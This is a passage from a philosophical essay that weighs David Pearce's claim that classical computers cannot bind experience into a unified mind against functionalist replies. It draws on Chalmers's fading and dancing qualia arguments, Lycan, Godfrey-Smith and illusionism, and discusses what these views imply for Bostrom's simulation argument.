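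This uncertainty also weakens Bostrom's argument. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith stresses in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023) that the simulation argument is supposed to start from our scientific picture of the world and show that it gives us reason to doubt that same picture. Once a defender says that the real physics might be quite different, the simulation hypothesis becomes an ordinary sceptical possibility, with no calculation to show that it is likely. Godfrey-Smith adds that someone who takes such doubts seriously should also doubt her memories, including her memory of the reasoning that led to those doubts.

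### Brains in vats

A living brain could also receive all its sensations from a computer, as in the film *The Matrix*. Its experience would be as unified as ours, because it would be the same kind of brain. Pearce accepts that his reasoning does not exclude this possibility. In *Innocence Lost* (2002), the philosopher Barry Dainton used such cases to extend the simulation argument to people who doubt that computers can be conscious. He distinguished "hard" simulations, produced by interfering with a brain, from "soft" ones, produced by software alone.

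Vats support Bostrom's argument much less well than software does, though. To reproduce every life in human history with brains in vats, a civilisation would have to grow roughly a hundred billion brains and feed each one for a lifetime. It might manage this once, but it could hardly do it a million times, as Bostrom's planet-sized computer could. Godfrey-Smith makes the same point about energy. The machines in *The Matrix* farm people for electricity, but they would have to put in more energy as food than they got out.

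Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, add that mature civilisations would have little reason to make many such brains. People mostly use virtual worlds for adventure and fantasy, but our lives contain much boredom and pain. Summers and Arvan also expect a civilisation that survives long enough to mature to be too decent to imprison people in vats. These are guesses about very different beings, and future historians might find our boredom interesting. The resources that vats would require are a more reliable reason to expect few of them.

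### Similar conclusions without quantum minds

Summers and Arvan reach the conclusion about vats without relying on Pearce's quantum proposal. They begin with evidence that the brain is partly an analogue computer, one that uses continuously varying physical quantities instead of separate digits. For example, nerve impulses of different sizes can have different effects, and neurons can influence each other through electric fields. In an analogue device such as a mercury thermometer, the mercury physically expands, whereas a digital simulation only calculates numbers that represent the expansion.

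They also consider panpsychism, the view that experience, or something close to it, is a basic feature of the physical world like mass or charge. They argue that if panpsychism is true, a brain may need to combine these basic qualities in an analogue way, and a digital simulation would only represent them. Building an analogue computer that combined them might amount to building another brain. In that case, we could live in a simulation only as brains in vats, and they call the probability of this "immeasurably small".

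That is too strong for the evidence they give. If panpsychism is true, silicon chips have basic qualities too, and the voltages inside them also vary continuously. Summers and Arvan need a reason why the qualities in a chip would not combine into an experience like ours. Pearce offers one in his argument that bits stay separate. Without such a reason, their case supports doubt about substrate-independence but not near-certainty that it is false. They concede that substrate-independence may be true.

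Godfrey-Smith bases his doubts on ordinary neuroscience, particularly the brain's electrical oscillations, which a simulation would represent but not have. Drawing on the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, he suggests that these oscillations, which spread across large regions of the brain, interact with the brief spikes of single neurons, and that experience depends on both. The oscillations make some spikes more likely, and exactly when a neuron fires can determine which group of neurons it is working with. Software is the only way to make simulated minds with modest resources, so if software can't be conscious, he expects few of them to exist.

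This is easier to believe than Pearce's proposal because researchers can measure the oscillations. However, Godfrey-Smith says he cannot show that substrate-independence is false. In *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers* (2025), he explains that he was partly objecting to Chalmers's use of a "perfect" brain simulation as a step towards conscious software. His case is therefore mainly for the modest claim that Bostrom's premise lacks support.

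### Could consciousness be evidence that we are simulated?

All these arguments treat consciousness as a possible sign that we are not simulated. Chalmers accepts the conditional claim that "if simulations cannot be conscious, our consciousness rules out the pure simulation hypothesis", the hypothesis that we are software. Walter Barta quotes this line in his 2024 draft paper *Zombies in the Basement?* and raises the opposite possibility, that only simulated beings can be conscious and the unsimulated creatures who built the computers feel nothing. Our consciousness would then prove that we are simulated. Barta argues that if we treat the two possibilities as equally plausible, they cancel out and consciousness is no sign either way.

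Whether they cancel depends on whether a person counts unconscious figures among those she might have been. Suppose again that there are ten simulated people for every unsimulated one, and that she gives a credence of 0.1 to the view that only unsimulated beings can be conscious, 0.1 to the view that only simulated beings can be, and 0.8 to the view that both can. If she counts unconscious figures, Barta is exactly right, and her credence in being simulated stays at 0.91. If she counts only conscious beings and doesn't weight worlds by how many they contain, her credence falls to 0.83. It falls because her chance of being simulated drops from 10/11 to 0 in the worlds where only unsimulated beings are conscious, but rises only from 10/11 to 1 in the worlds where only simulated beings are.

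It is also doubtful that the two views deserve equal credence. Barta argues that they do, because each of us knows only our own substrate from the inside, and if we are simulated, our apparent brains are not evidence about real ones. That is a good reason not to rule out conscious silicon, but it does not explain why the same organisation would produce experience in a computer but not in a living brain. Pearce at least proposes a reason why a brain would produce experience and a computer would not, which is that a computer's bits stay separate.

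## How do functionalists reply?

Few functionalists have answered Pearce by name. In online discussions, readers often object that his view brings back dualism. If a computer could calculate everything a brain does and still feel nothing, they say, experience must be something added to the physics. In a forum question-and-answer session, *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, Pearce repeated that classical computers cannot solve the binding problem, but most of the questions he answered were about suffering and predators. Gómez Emilsson believed for four years that functionalism was the only possible theory of mind, but changed his view after tens of hours of conversation with Pearce. The most developed replies are general defences of conscious machines that were not written with Pearce in mind.

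### Unity as something a system does

A functionalist can say that unity consists in what a system can do with its information. The spectator at the football match knows that the player on the left is in red and running towards the goal. She can report all of this together, remember it and shout a warning because of it. On this account, colour, position and motion are bound when they are available together to the processes behind speech, memory and action. We also use this standard to detect failures of binding, as Coslett and Lie did when they identified K.E.'s difficulty from what he could not report.

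A program can easily make separate pieces of information available together. It could distinguish Cohen's two displays of triangles and squares by using a file that lists each object's colour and shape in one row. Nobody thinks the file has experiences, so functionalists must require far more, perhaps the whole organisation of a human brain. *Function and Phenomenology* argues that experience is identical to certain functions that carry information and control behaviour, rather than something that emerges from them. The essay defends this as the simplest hypothesis and adds that it explains why the structure of experience matches the organisation of the brain. If this hypothesis is right, a computer with the right functions would not need a separate process to join its information into one experience.

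Pearce's pixel thought experiment is limited as an objection to functionalism, because functionalists do not normally think that single bits have experiences. The problem of how tiny experiences combine arises mainly for views like Pearce's, on which experience is everywhere.

Pearce told Vinding that separate specks would not blend "in virtue of their functional role". Joint availability might explain why the spectator shouts the right warning, but in his view it does not explain why she experiences one scene. He is right that felt unity does not obviously follow from joint availability, but the redness of a shirt does not obviously follow from any function either, so binding is not a special difficulty for functionalism. This reply won't convince anyone who denies that experience can be a function, but those who accept that have little reason to make an exception for its unity.

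Pearce also thinks that binding gives animals abilities that digital machines lack, a claim that is easier to check. In 2010, he wrote that even the most sophisticated silicon robots were "lame in a real-world setting", and predicted that classical computers would never efficiently perform complex real-world tasks that require binding. Machine vision can now perform some demanding tasks. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, reported a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Pearce's answer, which he gave Vinding in general terms, is that programmers work around their machines' inability to bind. This defends his claim about experience, because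 a machine could detect a tumour without feeling anything, but it defends his prediction about abilities less well, because a machine that combines the right features through a workaround still completes the task. The trial is only a weak test of that prediction, since a mammogram is a still image and radiologists shared the work. But unless Pearce says in advance which tasks no workaround could manage, no machine's success could count as evidence against his prediction.

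### Neurons are separate too

*Qualitative Experience in Machines*, by the philosopher William Lycan (2009), defends the "goose-gander thesis", which holds that every objection to experience in machines is equally a problem for experience in human beings. Anyone who disagrees has to find a relevant difference between the two. The difference Pearce proposes is that a computer's bits stay separate, but neurons appear to be separate as well. If separateness prevented unified experience, humans would not have it either.

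Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, makes a similar point about a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. Block imagined the population of China reproducing the functional organisation of a brain, and thought it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for 10^11 neurons to produce consciousness, yet they do. He could say the same about Vinding's computer made of lighthouses. Our sense of what is bizarre is a poor guide here, because we would never have predicted that brains could be conscious.

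Pearce raised this problem himself when he spoke to Vinding, and his quantum conjecture is an attempt to solve it. The disagreement comes down to three claims that cannot all be true:

- Separate parts cannot add up to a unified experience.
- The working parts of a waking brain are separate.
- Human beings have unified experience.

Functionalists think separate parts can add up to a unified experience. Pearce thinks they cannot, so he denies that the brain's parts are separate in the way that matters. Probably the most damaging reply to him is that his position is harder to defend. Anatomy and Tegmark's estimates of decoherence both suggest that neurons are separate, at least in their quantum states, and his claim that separate parts cannot combine rests mainly on the difficulty of seeing how they could.

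It does not show that a digital computer could be a bound subject, though. Neurons might be less separate than bits for a reason that doesn't involve quantum coherence. Godfrey-Smith's electrical oscillations are one candidate, since engineers try to make the parts of a computer influence each other only through the intended connections. A critic of digital minds could argue from that difference, but would have to give up Pearce's claim that only quantum-coherent states have the required unity.

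### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Lycan imagines a woman called Henrietta whose nervous system is being attacked by a virus. Surgeons replace a few of her neurons with tiny electronic devices that do the same work, then a few more, until none of the original tissue is left. She behaves as she always did and says that her inner life is as rich as ever. Anyone who thinks that machines cannot feel must hold that at some point she became "no more sentient than a pocket calculator". Lycan concludes that her critics have a heavy burden of proof, though he does not claim to have proved that she is conscious.

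Chalmers turns this kind of story into two arguments that any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, have the same kind of experience. To specify a functional organisation, one lists a system's components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs from outside. The list does not mention what the components are made of.

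His "fading qualia" argument begins by supposing, for the sake of argument, that a silicon copy of a person would have no experience:

1. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would. They continue until the whole brain consists of chips. The functional organisation never changes, so neither does the person's behaviour.
2. The person's experience was vivid at the start and is absent at the end, so it must have either vanished suddenly or faded.
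3. If it vanished suddenly, the replacement of one neuron switched off a whole field of experience. That would be a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know.
4. If it faded, there was a halfway stage. Chalmers calls the person at this stage Joe and puts him at a basketball game, where Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only pale pink and murky brown.
5. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that the experience never faded.

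The "dancing qualia" argument also covers the possibility that chips would support experiences of a different kind:

1. Suppose that a man sees red where his silicon copy sees blue. Surgeons could get from his brain to the copy's in ten equal steps. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot lead from red to blue, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference.
2. Take two brains on either side of that step. They differ only in one small circuit, which is neural in one and silicon in the other. Surgeons install the silicon circuit in the first brain as a backup, with a switch.
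3. Each time they flip the switch, the apple on the man's desk changes from red to blue or back again.
4. His functional organisation is the same either way, so he cannot exclaim, hesitate or form the thought that something has changed. He stares at the apple and notices nothing.

Chalmers considers this even less plausible than Joe's situation. He offers both arguments as reasons to find his principle plausible, not as proofs. He says performing the switching experiment would be pointless because we know the man would report no change. Someone who doubts that chips can be conscious will expect the same report.

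On Pearce's view, this process would turn the spectator at the football match from a bound subject into a micro-experiential zombie. If his quantum conjecture is right, a classical chip could not join the coherent state that carries her experience, so each replacement might remove something from the scene she experiences. The players could lose their colours or disappear one by one while she went on describing all 22. If a switch controlled the cells that handle motion, the match could freeze and restart in her experience without her noticing. Actual disorders of binding, by contrast, change what people can say and do, as K.E.'s did.

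Pearce could say that the scene breaks up all at once, leaving nobody to be mistaken. But then a single chip would make the difference between a person and a collection of specks, and Chalmers finds such a sudden break implausible.

Pearce's better answer is to deny that the chips could do the neurons' work. He does not seem to have replied to the replacement argument directly, but his other remarks suggest this answer. In a social media post, he called himself an "uber-functionalist". He wrote that a silicon computer can copy a classical computer made of carbon and that neither has a subject, but that binding has been extremely useful to animals for 540 million years. If binding helps the brain function and classical chips cannot bind, a brain should begin to malfunction as surgeons replace its neurons with chips. The spectator would lose track of the players and say so.

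Chalmers allows that silicon might be unable to duplicate the function of neurons. In that case, no silicon system would have the same functional organisation, and his principle would not apply. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, also notes that the principle is consistent with laws of nature that allow only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires. Pearce could therefore accept Chalmers's principle and still deny that a digital computer could be a bound subject.

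If neurons shared an entangled state, Pearce would have a further reason to resist the argument about surgeons replacing neurons with chips, because a single neuron might not have a separate function for a chip to copy. But this answer also commits him to claims about how neurons behave. Superpositions decohere in a tiny fraction of a second, and in that time they would have to affect which neurons fire. Chips that copied only the ordinary inputs and outputs of neurons would also have to fail. Chalmers sees little evidence that neurons do anything a computer could not calculate, and Tegmark's estimates make it look unlikely that superpositions affect which neurons fire.

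### What an emulation would say

A computer running a perfect emulation of Pearce's brain would give interviews about phenomenal binding, describe the unity of its visual field and insist that no digital computer could have such an experience. A comment under *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, a forum thread about Mogensen's paper, argues that introspection would give a simulated brain and its biological original the same beliefs about their experiences. The emulation's program would fully explain why it made these statements. If Pearce's brain goes through the same steps, those steps also explain his statements, and his confidence that his experience is unified is no better as evidence than the emulation's.

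Lycan adds that we ordinarily judge other people to be conscious from their behaviour, without checking what is inside them. He describes an android called Harry who behaves like a human being in every situation and so gives us the same evidence. Other facts about Harry could outweigh this evidence, but somebody has to produce them. Douglas Long, in a comment on Lycan's essay, objects that a machine might reproduce the behaviour of someone in pain without expressing any pain of its own. This is a reasonable worry about an emulation, whose way of talking would come from a conscious person.

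Pearce answers that binding has effects. He told Joy that if experience made no difference to what a brain does, conscious beings could not talk about experience as he was doing. So he would deny that his brain and a classical emulation go through the same steps. He grants that an "unphysically vast" classical computer could copy his behaviour, and so could an unphysically vast look-up table, which would list a response to every possible series of inputs. A table covering only 1,000-character messages, written with a set of 30 characters, would need 30^1,000 entries, or about 10^1,477, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Functionalists can agree that the table would have no mind, because its internal organisation would be nothing like a brain's.

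Pearce can consistently say that binding causes his remarks and that a machine without binding could produce the same remarks in another way. But he has to say whether the ordinary firing of neurons is enough to account for human behaviour. If it isn't, because quantum states also play a part, an emulation that models only the firing should fail to reproduce that behaviour in ways researchers could observe. If it is enough, an emulation of manageable size could say everything Pearce says, and quantum binding would not be needed to explain why he says it. What physicists know about decoherence makes it more likely that firing is enough.

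Although the emulation's statements would not prove that it was conscious, they would show that nobody can tell bound subjects from emulations by asking them how certain they are. An emulated philosopher would also argue, "I am a bound subject, so I am not in a simulation". Pearce's view allows for this, because no subject would be there to draw the false conclusion. Functionalists think the emulated philosopher would be a subject who wrongly concluded that she was not in a simulation.

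The complaint about dualism is less successful. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Zombies! Zombies?* discusses a zombie that is identical to a person down to the last atom but supposedly has no experiences. Pearce rejects such zombies too, and told Joy that they are "an oxymoron". But a computer emulating a brain is a different physical system from the brain, so a physicalist can consistently say that only one of them has experiences. One commenter on Lycan's essay compares an emulation to a simulated thunderstorm, which doesn't make the ground wet. Functionalists can answer that a simulated pocket calculator really does add. Neither comparison settles whether experience is more like rain or more like addition.

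### Is the unity only apparent?

Illusionists hold that experience seems to have special inner qualities that it does not have. An illusionist about binding would say that a brain represents colours, shapes and movements as parts of one scene present to one subject, but has no further unity that a theory must explain. A brain can represent a red shirt without being red, and perhaps it can represent a unified world without being unified. If so, Pearce cannot infer from the apparent unity of his mind that its physical state is unified. He relies on a similar distinction between a physical state and what it represents when he says that a quantum superposition can carry the experience of an ordinary cat.

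People sometimes overestimate what their experience contains. The spectator may feel she sees the whole pitch sharply, but she can read only the shirt numbers near the centre of her gaze. If she can be wrong about the detail in her experience, she might also be wrong about its unity.

Pearce dismisses this kind of view. He told Vinding that some materialists try to save physicalism by disavowing their own consciousness, which he called "denialism". He argued that the contents of our own experience are the only evidence we have directly, so a theory that is inconsistent with them fails. This is persuasive against anyone who denies experience altogether, since an illusion of agony would presumably still hurt, but less so against someone who accepts that we have experiences and denies only that they have any unity beyond joint availability. Pearce could reply that 22 players cannot even seem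 to be on one pitch unless someone experiences them together. An illusionist would say that they seem to be together because the spectator judges that they are, and that separate neurons can produce this judgement. Most people will find this hard to believe while watching a match, but that is only a weak reason to doubt illusionism, because illusionists expect the illusion to be convincing.

Illusionism would help Bostrom's argument. If our unity consists only in how our brains represent themselves and the world, a simulated brain with the same representations would be as unified as we are. Its lack of a unified physical state would then be no reason to leave it out of his count of observers.
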